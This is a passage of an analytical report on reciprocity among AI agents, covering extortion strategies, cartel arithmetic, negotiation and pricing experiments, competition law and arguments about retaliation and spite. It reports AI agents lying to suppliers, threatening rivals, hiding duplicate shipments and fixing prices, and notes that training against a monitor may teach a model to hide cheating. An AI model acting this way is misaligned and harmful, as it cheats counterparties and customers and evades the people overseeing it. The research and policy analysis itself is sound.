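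The agent should also never give back more than its principal received. With that cap, the furniture maker can't lose by reciprocating, whatever the supplier's motives. The supplier would get back at most what its £10 favour was worth to the furniture maker, and nothing for waiving the handling fee if other suppliers never charge one. The cap would also stop the agent from giving up the £300 discount in return for the £200 late fee, though it could still offer £200.

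### Extortion

A partner can exploit a reciprocating agent without deceiving it, by choosing when to cooperate so that the agent's best reply is to accept an unfair split.

Press and Dyson (2012) discovered how to do this in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. They proved that a player who remembers only the previous round can force a fixed relationship between the two players' long-run average scores, whatever the other player does. An extortioner picks a factor χ, greater than 1, and enforces

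own average − 1 = χ × (partner's average − 1).

Mutual defection gives each player 1 point, so the extortioner takes χ times as much as its partner of whatever they gain above that. These probabilities produce a factor of 3:

| What happened in the last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates now |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 (85 per cent) |
| The extortioner cooperated and the partner defected | 1/2 (50 per cent) |
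| The extortioner defected and the partner cooperated | 7/26 (27 per cent) |
| Both defected | 0 |

Now let the partner always cooperate, and let c be the share of rounds in which the extortioner cooperates. In the long run,

c = (11/13) × c + (7/26) × (1 − c),

which gives c = 7/11. The partner averages 3 × 7/11 ≈ 1.91 points. The extortioner averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 ≈ 3.73. Its gain over mutual defection is 2.73, three times the partner's 0.91.

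The same calculation for other partners gives these long-run averages:

| Partner's strategy | Partner's average | Extortioner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1.91 | 3.73 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving one defection in three | 1.54 | 2.62 |
| Cooperates at random, half the time | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |

The partner can raise its own score only by raising the extortioner's three times as much. If it keeps adjusting its play to earn more, it will end up cooperating in every round. If it refuses to cooperate on principle, its score falls from 1.91 to 1. It is like someone offered a low share in the ultimatum game, except that the offer is repeated every round.

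Tit-for-tat gets an equal share against an extortioner because it never falls more than one defection behind. But the extortioner's equation allows equal scores only when both players score 1, so cooperation collapses. Generous tit-for-tat scores more than 1 by forgiving some defections, but the extortioner gets most of the gain.

When a player refuses to give in, the extortioner loses 2.73 points a round and the refuser loses 0.91. Extortion is a poor strategy against anyone who doesn't give in completely. Against generous tit-for-tat, the extortioner averages 2.62 points, but it would have earned 3 by cooperating. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested extortion against human players in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*. The extortionate programs outscored each person they played, but people refused to cooperate fully with them, and the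 programs earned less than generous ones did.

A supplier could extort a purchasing agent by sending short boxes now and then, and sending more of them whenever the agent complains. An agent that judged each order separately would find that complaining lost more than it recovered, and would stop complaining. The owner can prevent this by telling the supplier in advance how many short boxes she will tolerate before she changes supplier. Unlike Press and Dyson's players, she can also switch partners, so she has no reason to settle for 1.91 points a round if another firm would give her the equivalent of 2.5.

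### Can models tell when someone is misleading them?

An agent can return good for good only if it can tell what the other side has done. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested honesty and credulity by having five models, each as both buyer and seller, haggle over groceries such as rice and soap. The buyer had a maximum price and the seller a minimum. In each of up to six rounds, both sides named a price and sent a message. They traded at the midpoint once the buyer's bid reached or exceeded the seller's price. In some games, one side knew both limits, while the other knew only its own limit and a range containing its opponent's.

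GPT-5.2, one of the five models, also read all the conversations and scored them from 0 to 4. When only one side knew both limits, that side averaged 1.0 to 1.3 for honesty, depending on the model and role. A score of 1 means misleading but technically true, and 2 means keeping quiet without lying. The uninformed side averaged 2.2 to 2.7 for credulity, where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them.

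With every model, the uninformed side took most of the gain from a trade, contrary to what bargaining theory predicts. Uninformed buyers got 58 to 70 per cent, and uninformed sellers 62 to 68 per cent. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the informed side's claims were too weak to move the price, while it moved towards the prices the uninformed side named. The sellers in Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations likewise gained nothing from knowing what the buyer wanted. So these models misled each other without profiting from it, but they might not resist a competent liar.

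The result changed when Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for its own profit. In one version, the trained seller got untrained buyers to pay more on average than their maximum price, so the buyers would have been better off without a deal. The seller's honesty score fell by up to 0.72. When the researchers trained both sides together, the models closed fewer deals, and in some conditions the total gain fell by up to 14 per cent of what was available.

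Training made the model's prices more aggressive but left its messages as bland as before. A filter that looked for threats or suspicious claims would have missed the problem, but a simple rule against paying more than the maximum would have prevented every loss. Each negotiation was a one-off, so a victim could not treat a liar differently next time.

Anthropic's test with the four scouts did give the listener that chance. In each episode the listener made 10 to 15 decisions, with no warning that a source might be unreliable. Anthropic compared the listener with two simple policies, one that trusted every report and one that ignored the liar as soon as two other scouts had contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the second policy. But the liar lied at a fixed rate, which makes it easier to catch than a swindler who tells the truth until the large order.

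Making agents more suspicious would solve only part of the problem. In a second test, Anthropic divided the facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents. The shared facts pointed to the wrong choice, and facts held by only one agent pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of other models only 17 to 36 per cent, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. An agent that discounts any claim made by only one source will be harder to fool, but it will also ignore the one supplier who truthfully warns it that a batch of hinges is faulty.

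### Training models to cooperate conditionally

Developers could try to train agents that cooperate with cooperators and resist everyone else. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely the better they turn out for the agent, tends not to produce such agents. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with this method in social dilemmas became opportunists that could exploit even advanced commercial models.

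They then used a method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for a player than that player's average in the same situation. Ordinary training strengthens or weakens an action according to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment adds a second term. Leaving out the discount for distant rounds, the weight on an action is

own advantage + β × (sum of own past advantages) × (partner's advantage),

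where β sets how much the second term matters. Take a favour that costs the agent 1 point and gives the partner 3, with β = 0.5. If the dealings so far have gone well for the agent, with past advantages of +2, the weight is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 3 = +2, and training makes the favour more likely. If they have gone badly, with past advantages of −2, the weight is −1 − 3 = −4, and training makes it less likely. The formula thus builds in both positive and negative reciprocity. Piche and colleagues report that the resulting models achieved higher joint payoffs across several games and still resisted greedy partners.

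In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a small model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with moral principles written into the reward. One version rewarded the model for the two players' total payoff. Another penalised it for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated. They found that such rewards could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy, and that some of what it learned carried over to other simple games.

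A penalty for betraying a cooperator leaves a model much less open to exploitation than a reward for the players' total points. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating raises the total from 5 to 6 if the partner cooperates, and from 2 to 5 if the partner defects. A model rewarded only for the total would therefore cooperate with everyone, and a defector could exploit it repeatedly. The penalty applies only when the model defects after its partner has cooperated. If the model is also rewarded for its own points, a penalty of more than 2 removes the gain from betraying a cooperator, and the model can still defect against a defector without being penalised.

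Both methods depend on games in which each move has a clear label and a known payoff. A purchasing agent would have to apply the lesson to late parcels and ambiguous emails, which differ from these games much more than one simple game differs from another.

### Training Claude to resist other agents

Anthropic tried a more direct approach with Claude Opus 4.7, training it in business skills and in withstanding hostile agents. Some of the results appear in Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a year, finding suppliers by email, negotiating prices and managing stock. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can message and trade with one another.

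The threats and refused refunds that Anderson traces to this training took place in the Arena, along with lies and illegal cartels. He says all of them disappeared with Opus 4.8. The original reports support only part of that account. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 confirms that the training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty" and that the company removed it for that reason. The card discusses the single-player simulation and does not mention cartels or threats.

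Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) shows that price-fixing became less frequent but did not stop. Opus 4.8 often threatened rivals with a price war if they undercut an agreed price. Andon Labs found none of the other deceptive or power-seeking conduct, such as lying about refunds, that it had seen in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

Even when Opus 4.8 rejected an unethical plan, its reasoning seemed to depend on the risk of punishment. It turned down one price-fixing deal as "risky and probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused on ethical grounds. An agent that is honest only because it fears being caught may act dishonestly when it thinks nobody is checking. However, Opus 4.8 often knew it was in a simulation, so it may reason differently in a real shop.

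The improvement in conduct came with a large drop in earnings. These are the final balances at two settings for how much the model reasons:

| Model | Maximum effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $7,971 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,992 | $5,787 |

Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 fell for scams more easily than Opus 4.7 and negotiated worse deals. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in a single run. Opus 4.7 also talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted.

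The missing training probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Opus 4.8 earned 73 per cent less than its predecessor at maximum effort, but only 27 per cent less at high effort. Andon Labs suspects that the longer reasoning filled the model's working memory, so it summarised its past more often and lost more information. Opus 4.8 also left its machine mostly empty and overpriced its drinks, mistakes unrelated to trusting the wrong people. Anthropic has not published a comparison of two models that differ only in this training.

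Later models' earnings recovered, but their honesty did not. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier models' behaviour. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 then set a record with an average balance of $11,182, while inventing bids from rival suppliers. By September 2026, Andon Labs had reported that Opus 5.5 (average balance $9,235), GPT-6 Sol ($14,428) and Grok 4.7 ($10,537) did not collude but all deceived their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

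Vending-Bench scores a model on its final balance, so a dollar saved by spotting a fraudulent wholesaler counts the same as a dollar gained by cheating an honest one. Training on such a score would encourage both. Anderson doubts that adding a second model to watch for bad behaviour would solve this, because as long as cheating raises the score, training also encourages the first model to hide it.

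A better score would measure what the agent loses to fraudulent suppliers separately from what it takes unfairly from honest ones. Developers could do this by mixing both kinds of supplier in the same simulation. Opus 4.8 would do badly on the first measure, and Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 would do badly on the second. Developers could then apply the penalty that Tennant and colleagues used in the prisoner's dilemma to the second measure alone, so that the agent would lose reward for cheating an honest supplier but not for refusing to pay a fraudulent one.

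## How reciprocity can sustain collusion

Tennant and colleagues used a penalty to train a model not to betray a partner that has just cooperated. This is good behaviour when a furniture maker deals with its hinge supplier. But between two competing hinge suppliers, cooperating may mean keeping the price high, and betrayal may mean offering customers a discount. A model that never betrays a cooperator would then sustain a cartel by keeping its price high as long as its competitor did.

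Collusion is cooperation among agents that harms those they are supposed to compete for or serve. The same conduct that sustains honest cooperation can sustain collusion. For example, sellers can keep prices high if each holds its price as long as the others do and answers a price cut with cuts of its own. The sellers are playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and their customers, who are not players, pay higher prices in every round in which the sellers cooperate.

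### How many sellers can hold a price?

Suppose three suppliers make identical hinges at a cost of £2 each, and customers will buy 3,000 a month at any price up to £3. If all three charge £3, they share a profit of £3,000 a month, or £1,000 each. If one supplier cuts its price to £2.99, it gets every order and earns £2,970 that month. The other two then start a permanent price war, in which all three sell at cost.

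Now let n sellers share a monopoly profit of M equally in each round, with a chance p of another round. A seller that keeps to the high price can expect

M/n + p × M/n + p² × M/n + … = M / (n × (1 − p)).

A seller that undercuts by a penny gets almost all of M once and nothing afterwards. Holding the price is at least as good when

M / (n × (1 − p)) ≥ M,

which means 1 − p ≤ 1/n, and so

p ≥ 1 − 1/n.

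The threshold is 1/2 for two sellers, as it was for grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma. It rises to 2/3 for three sellers and 7/8 for eight. Extra sellers make a cartel harder to sustain because each loyal member gets a smaller share, while the profit from undercutting stays the same.

The formula assumes that the sellers have equal costs, that each could supply the whole market, and that customers always buy the cheapest hinge. It also assumes that no new seller enters, that p never changes, and that everyone sees a price cut before the next round. If an undercutter could collect M for two rounds before the others responded, three sellers could sustain collusion only if p² ≥ 2/3, which means p must be at least about 0.82.

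Software makes the condition easier to meet because it can change prices often. Suppliers that set prices once a year and expect the market to last ten years have a p of 0.9, which is high enough for ten sellers. If their agents reset prices every month, the same ten years contain 120 rounds, and p is high enough for 120 sellers. But the formula shows only when a cartel could last. Selling at cost in every round is just as stable, and only experiments can show whether agents will settle on that or on collusion.

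### Matching to the penny

Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a market like this one, as part of the August 2026 research that included the fight over the program. All paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round three they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

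When the agents had no direct way to communicate, they used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but does not report how high the matched price was. Sellers with identical costs also end up charging the same price when they compete hard, but that price is close to cost. In the hinge market, customers would be harmed by a shared price of £3.00 but would benefit from one of £2.01.

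Copies of one model could all charge the same high price without rewarding or punishing one another, because they often make the same choice independently. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents building a game gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". A simple control would be to remove the listings board as well. If the copies still charged the same price without seeing one another's prices, similar reasoning would be the likely explanation.

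### Forcing one seller to cut its price

If reciprocity holds a cartel together, the other members should respond when one cheats. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test for this by copying a running market, including the agents' notes and histories, and forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price for a single round. Suppose both sellers were charging 1.81 and one is forced to charge 1.63. If its rival charges 1.63 in the next round of the copy but still 1.81 in the original, the rival has followed 100 per cent of the cut.

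Following part of a cut is ordinary competition. In this market, where the products differ slightly, a seller that cared only about its current profit would follow 29 to 44 per cent of it. Tran and Yu count a response as punishment if it exceeds that level and the cut doesn't pay. These are some of their results:

| Pricing agent | Share of the cut that the rival followed (per cent) | Did the cut pay? |
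|---|---|---|
| Q-learning program | 130 | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 101 | Unclear |
| gpt-oss-20b | 23 | Unclear |
| Qwen3-8B | 9 | Yes |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against tit-for-tat | 0 | Yes |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a cheat | 100 | No |

The last two rows show the same small model after different training. The version trained against tit-for-tat learned to avoid punishment but not to punish, while the version trained against an undercutting rival learned to match its price cuts. Each version earned nearly the full profits of a cartel when it played against a copy of itself, so the two pairs' sales figures would look alike. Yet in the pair trained against tit-for-tat, either seller could have gained by cutting its price. Enforcement was also weak in pairs trained against the undercutting rival. The table shows one of nine such training runs, and a 10 per cent price cut was unprofitable in only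 four of the nine.

Of nine pricing agents without special training, only GPT-5.2 punished a price cut, and just two of its eight sessions looked like a cartel. Most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one. Some high prices were mistakes. Before training, Qwen3-0.6B charged so much that it earned 13 per cent of what it would have made under competition.

Running the test on Anthropic's agents would show whether reciprocity helped sustain the matched prices. If the other sellers ignored a forced price cut, an owner could break the arrangement by telling one agent to undercut them, and could keep the extra customers.

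### Pricing programs before language models

The Q-learning program in the table comes from older research. Such a program learns by trial and error which price earns the most after each combination of the previous round's prices. In 2020, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello found that pairs of these programs settled on prices well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to undercut, the other cut its price too, and then both returned to the high price. They interpreted this as a scheme of reward and punishment.

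According to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), the programs punish for one round, then match each other at gradually rising prices until they are back where they started. This is far more forgiving than grim trigger. Forgiveness helps a cartel the same way it helps honest partners, by keeping one slip from ending the cooperation.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 new pairs and found the same drop and recovery. They then forced one program to raise its price. In 960 pairs, the other program cut its own price in response. Negative reciprocity can't explain that cut, because a price rise is a favour that lets a rival win more customers. In most pairs, prices returned to the same level whatever had disturbed them.

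A one-round undercut lost money in 92 per cent of pairs, which agrees with Tran and Yu's result. But when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible plan against each program, it raised profits by 17.5 per cent on average. Testing only one standard cut can therefore make a cartel look better protected against undercutting than it is. Most of the high prices also disappeared when the researchers stopped the programs from learning and paired them with programs they hadn't trained with. Each pair seems to have learned a routine that worked only between those two programs, whereas a true tit-for-tat player would apply its rule to any partner.

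### GPT-4 and its successors

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, replaced the Q-learning programs with GPT-4. Two agents set prices for 300 rounds and could communicate only through those prices. The instructions told each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation. One version also told the agent not to do anything to "undermine profitability", while the other told it that a lower price usually sells more.

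Both versions led to prices above the competitive level of 1.47. The agents reminded about lower prices charged 1.69 on average. The others charged more, sometimes above the monopoly price of 1.92, and their profits came close to a monopolist's. A firm could write either version without intending to fix prices.

Fish and colleagues tested whether agents kept prices up to avoid a price war. They returned to earlier points in the games and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding one. The agent's next price rose by 0.039 on average, for a product that cost 1 to make. This is good evidence that such reasoning affects prices, though the effect is small.

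Fish and colleagues have weaker evidence of actual punishment. Under the instructions that produced the highest prices, an agent's price fell by about 10 pence for every pound that its rival had cut in the previous round. Under the other instructions, it fell by about 2 pence. Both figures are below the 29 to 44 pence that Tran and Yu would expect from a seller that was not trying to punish its rival. The measures are only roughly comparable, because Fish and colleagues used price changes that arose naturally. Even so, GPT-4 may have feared price wars that its rival would never have started.

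Newer models still charge high prices. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2, which charged 1.79 on average. Tran and Yu's result for the same model suggests that it is also more likely to match a price cut.

The number of sellers matters, as the formula predicts. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of a DeepSeek model compete as sellers with no way to message each other. The markup over the competitive price was 22 per cent with two sellers, 36 per cent with three, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. The researchers had told the agents to value a pound in the next round at 95 pence now, which is patient enough for 20 sellers to collude under the simple formula. Five agents probably failed because they could not settle on a price together, which a private channel would let them do.

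### An auction with a chat channel

In *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, three buyers and three sellers traded in sealed-bid auctions for eight rounds. Each agent was a language model told to maximise its profit. The agents could message each other, and the instructions did not suggest what to say. When a bid met an asking price, the two sides traded at the midpoint.

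Some sellers took turns. One GPT-4o agent proposed that it would win this round and its rival the next, which is direct reciprocity at the buyers' expense. Models from different developers also tried to fix prices together, which cannot be explained by copies of the same model reasoning similarly. In one game, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both sellers, and each proposed a schedule of high asking prices for the group.

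OpenAI's o3 then read the records and gave each agent an "illegality score" out of 10. Grok 4 scored at least 7 in 75 per cent of its games, DeepSeek R1 in 71 per cent, Claude Opus 4 in 36 per cent and GPT-4o in 23 per cent. The study does not report that a competition lawyer checked these scores, and o3 was also one of the models tested.

The judge also seems to have counted some ordinary bargaining as collusion. It gave a DeepSeek agent 9 out of 10 for proposing a trade in which the agent would ask 49 and the other side would bid 49. In a sealed-bid auction, such a deal may break the rules and shut out other traders. But a hinge supplier and a furniture maker that agree on a price are doing nothing wrong. A judge that cannot distinguish this from price-fixing would punish the cooperation that markets depend on.

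The instructions may also have encouraged bad conduct. They described each agent as "solely" an "execution algorithm" and said that another system handled risk checks, so a model could have concluded that it wasn't responsible for legality. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a deployed agent would join a cartel. The messages between sellers are still clear evidence that these models could organise a cartel without being asked, as Claude models later did in Vending-Bench Arena.

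### Agreement and parallel conduct

Tran and Yu ask whether sellers would punish a price cut, but liability under competition law depends mainly on whether the sellers had an agreement. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition. A seller that sees a rival's public price and independently decides to match it has broken neither rule. In *Bell Atlantic v Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court rejected a complaint that described parallel conduct without enough facts to suggest an agreement.

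The legal question and the economic one can have different answers:

| | The sellers would punish a price cut | The sellers would not punish a price cut |
|---|---|---|
| **They agreed on a price** | An unlawful cartel that may last | An unlawful cartel that any member could profitably break |
| **They never agreed** | High prices that may last, though the law may not reach them | High prices from habit or error, with no agreement to prosecute |

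Anthropic's agents with a private channel belong in the top row. If employees had sent those messages, a court would have little trouble finding an agreement. It is less clear what a firm has agreed to when nobody there wrote or read the messages. Tran and Yu point out that the law was made for agreements between people. But firms would be unwise to rely on that, since a senior official at the US Justice Department said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance" (quoted by Fish and colleagues).

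The agents that used only the listings board belong in the bottom row, unless something else shows that they had an understanding. Shared data can make this harder to judge. Keppo and colleagues cite the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, which makes rent-setting software, over the use of competitors' non-public information. A common supplier can use landlords' private figures to set everyone's prices without the landlords exchanging messages.

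### Remedies, and what they cost honest partners

Most of the favours in the hinge trade are between a buyer and a seller, while a price cartel is usually among rivals. So a remedy can target dealings between rivals without affecting the March waiver or the June discount.

Closing private channels between competing sellers is the obvious first step, and it would have prevented the explicit price floors in Anthropic's experiment, though not the matching. In the auctions, when agents could no longer message others in the same role, some sellers arranged prices with buyers instead. A complete ban on these channels would also stop some honest help. A supplier whose machine breaks down may need to buy hinges from a rival to fill an order, and its customers benefit if it can. Recording the messages and keeping future prices out of them would still allow such help.

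Limiting what sellers see of one another's prices can also lower prices somewhat. When Keppo and colleagues hid the rival's price history from one of two DeepSeek agents, prices fell from 22 to 7 per cent above the competitive level. With GPT-5 Mini they fell from 57 per cent but were still 42 per cent above it. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents kept prices high when they saw the full history and chose a price every round. Agents that received summaries of their own profits and updated their plans every 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices. But customers need to compare prices, and a purchasing agent needs its own supplier's record to know whether a favour is due. The restriction should therefore cover only the data that a seller's agent receives about its rivals.

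Using different models does not always prevent collusion. Keppo and colleagues paired a large DeepSeek model with a smaller one, and prices stayed 21 per cent above the competitive level because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program did prevent stable collusion. The Q-learning program did not respond when the language model held prices steady to encourage cooperation. The same mismatch could harm an honest partnership if a supplier's software did not recognise a purchasing agent's concession as an invitation to make one in return.

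Audits have fewer side effects. A regulator or an online marketplace could copy a pricing agent, make a rival cut its price, and measure the agent's response. This tests how a seller responds to a rival's discount without affecting how it treats a customer's favour. The auditor would need the whole deployment, including the agent's memory and price feed, because Bichler and colleagues found that these affect prices, as do the model and the prompt. The auditor should also try several kinds of price cut, and a price rise. Asking the agent is no substitute, since GPT-4 told Fish and colleagues that it would not help anyone collude. Agents might also cooperate to evade the people or systems that oversee them, a risk that Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*.

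Instructions are cheap, but their effect varies. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, compared several remedies on two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents, using the instructions that had produced the highest prices with GPT-4. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, these were the averages over seven runs:

| Remedy | Price level |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57 |
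| A warning that the market is monitored | 0.24 |
| Expected damages deducted from profits | 0.08 |
| A third seller with random prices near the competitive level | −0.37 |

The deduction worked even though the agents did not know the rule behind it and saw only that they earned less when they set high prices. It would not affect a favour between a supplier and its customer unless the favour raised prices. Adding a third seller had the largest effect, but part of that is the usual effect of more competition, and a regulator cannot easily add a seller to a market.

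Being told to avoid collusion had a much larger effect on GPT-5 Mini. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, the prices set by two patient agents fell from 57 per cent above the competitive price to 29 per cent below it, close to cost. Few firms would volunteer to give their agents this instruction, and outsiders would find it hard to check whether they had.

The wording of such instructions also affects honest partners. An agent told never to cooperate with other agents might refuse to give a loyal customer extra time to pay. A hinge supplier could instead tell its agent to base prices on its own costs and orders, and never to discuss future prices with a rival or cut a price merely to punish one. The agent could still waive a late fee or lower its price to win business.

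## Arguments for and against building reciprocity into deployed agents

A firm can tell its agent what to do for customers and what to refuse rivals. Most firms will never write such instructions, so their agents will do whatever the developer trained them to do. The developer has to choose that behaviour without knowing who the agents will act for or deal with.

### The case for reciprocity

The argument for training agents to reciprocate comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma:

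1. Deployed agents will deal with the same counterparties again and again.
2. Counterparties exploit an agent that always cooperates, and an agent that always defects misses the gains from cooperation.
3. An agent that cooperates only with cooperators avoids both losses.
4. Therefore, deployed agents should reciprocate.

Premise 1 fits the furniture maker and its hinge supplier well, but it fits much less of the work agents do for the public, such as booking a room in a town the traveller will never visit again. Few pairs in a one-week market like *Project Deal* would trade twice, and a cheat can come back under a new name. So the argument covers long relationships between parties with established identities.

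Premise 2 leaves out third parties that can punish cheating. Courts enforce contracts, marketplaces ban sellers, and escrow services hold the buyer's money until the goods arrive. If a marketplace fines every defector f points, defecting against a cooperator earns 5 − f, compared with 3 for cooperating, and defecting against a defector earns 1 − f, compared with 0 for cooperating. A fine of more than 2 points therefore makes cooperation the better move whatever the other side does, even between strangers who meet once. An agent that always cooperated would face little risk of exploitation in such a marketplace.

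But outsiders can only enforce what they can check. A marketplace can count 460 hinges in a box meant for 500, but it can't tell whether the supplier searched the warehouse properly for the other 40. And no contract required supplier A to spend an afternoon on the furniture maker's parts list. The premise still holds for this kind of help, which is a small but valuable part of trade.

Conditional cooperation covers many strategies, and different ones do well against different opponents, but Premise 3 treats it as a single strategy. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, no group of newcomers with other strategies can spread. *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Boyd and Lorberbaum, 1987) proves that no deterministic strategy is evolutionarily stable when further rounds are likely enough.

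Tit-for-tat can lose ground to a more forgiving strategy, tit for two tats, when a few players arrive who defect in the first round and then copy their partner's last move. Tit-for-tat falls into alternating retaliation with these players and averages 2.5 points a round. Tit for two tats ignores the opening defection, cooperates with them from the second round onwards, and averages nearly 3. The two strategies score the same in all their other games, so tit for two tats spreads. Once it is common, players who defect every other round can exploit it.

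The theorem weakens the argument less than its title suggests, because a purchasing agent only needs a rule that works with the suppliers it meets, even if another rule could beat it. Boyd also showed in 1989 that a modified tit-for-tat can be stable if players sometimes make mistakes, as warehouse staff do. Still, a developer will have to keep revising the rule, because counterparties will learn it and adapt.

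Even if all three premises were always true, they would support only strategic reciprocity, which gives an agent no reason to repay a favour on the last order of hinges. A defender could answer that suppliers help more freely if they expect repayment even at the end. That is plausible, but the owner can get the same benefit by promising to settle all favours before she closes an account and telling her agent to keep the promise. This requires a reliable model, but not one inclined to repay favours on its own.

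### The case against retaliation

The opposing argument concerns only negative reciprocity:

1. A slight to an agent rarely harms its principal.
2. An agent has no authority to punish anyone on its principal's behalf.
3. Developers copy one disposition across millions of dealings.
4. Therefore, agents should not retaliate.

Premise 1 is right about insults, which do the furniture maker no harm, but not about lies and broken promises, because a supplier that deceives the agent about its stock has deceived the furniture maker. People who favour reciprocity add that harmless slights lead to harmful ones, because suppliers who learn that an agent never responds to slights will start sending its principal underfilled boxes.

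They have a point, and a refund alone may not deter a cheat. Take a supplier that gains £40 by leaving 40 hinges out of a box, and a furniture maker that notices four times in five. If the supplier merely refunds the £40 when caught, it still gains £8 on average. To remove the gain, it must lose an extra amount F when caught, where

0.8 × (40 + F) ≥ 40,

so F must be at least £10. The contract could set a £10 charge for short deliveries, or the supplier could stand to lose an order on which it makes more than £10. An agent that applies an agreed charge, or moves an order because it expects more short boxes, is responding without retaliating. It doesn't have to decide how much the supplier deserves to suffer.

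Premise 2 holds unless the principal says otherwise. Withholding an undisputed payment puts the furniture maker's money and credit at risk, and only its owner can decide to take that risk. She could authorise her agent in advance to punish suppliers, but she can't authorise it to keep money she owes them, because she has no right to keep that money herself, even if she is angry with them. If she has already left the choice of supplier to the agent, it can move an order to another supplier without special permission.

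Premise 3 has no close parallel among human buyers, since a buyer at one firm who holds grudges affects only that firm's suppliers. If agents running on one model checked five million honest deliveries a day, mistook one in 10,000 for a deliberate slight, and retaliated each time, they would punish innocent suppliers 500 times a day. Some of those suppliers' agents might run on the same model and retaliate in turn.

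Copying makes passivity dangerous as well. A cheat who learns that one agent never responds to being cheated has learned the same about every agent built on that model. Copying also, in a sense, turns one-off dealings into repeated ones. The furniture maker may deal with a supplier only once, but the model behind its agent deals with similar suppliers all day. If suppliers know that the model turns down unfair offers, all its users will get better offers.

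When an agent turns down a bad offer, its owner can lose money for the benefit of other users. Suppose a refusal loses the furniture maker a deal worth £20 and improves later offers to 1,000 other users by 5p each. The other users gain £50 in total, but she bears the £20 loss. She might well accept a general rule like this if the developer told her about it, since other people's agents would be turning down bad offers for her benefit too. If nobody told her, the agent would be spending her money to help strangers without her agreement.

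So the premises about authority and copying count heavily against punishment an agent improvises. They don't count against agreed charges, caution, buying elsewhere or returning favours, so someone can accept the whole argument and still want agents to reciprocate kindness.

### How training could produce spite

A supporter of deterrence might want agents that punish only as much as is useful, but training may produce spiteful agents, which would be worse. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate what others want as an end in itself. Vengefulness is spite towards those who seem to have done wrong. An agent that punishes only to prevent later harm is not spiteful by this definition.

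We can write spite as a weight, s, on the other side's losses. Suppose that withholding a payment would cost the furniture maker £100 in legal fees and the supplier £400. An agent without spite sees only the £100 loss, and pays. With s = 0.3, the agent values withholding the payment at

−100 + 0.3 × 400 = +20,

and goes ahead. Both firms end up poorer, which is why Macé and colleagues expect spite to make destructive conflicts more likely.

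Training could produce spite in several ways. If developers select whichever agent outscores the others, an agent can win by harming its rivals as well as by raising its own score. When two agents compete on the difference between their scores, taking a point from the rival is worth as much as gaining one. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* addresses the same problem in prisoner's dilemma tournaments, where organisers have to decide how to reward the results. Spite can also work as a threat, because others give way to an agent that they believe will accept heavy losses to hurt them. Models also learn from people, who often take revenge even when it serves no purpose as deterrence.

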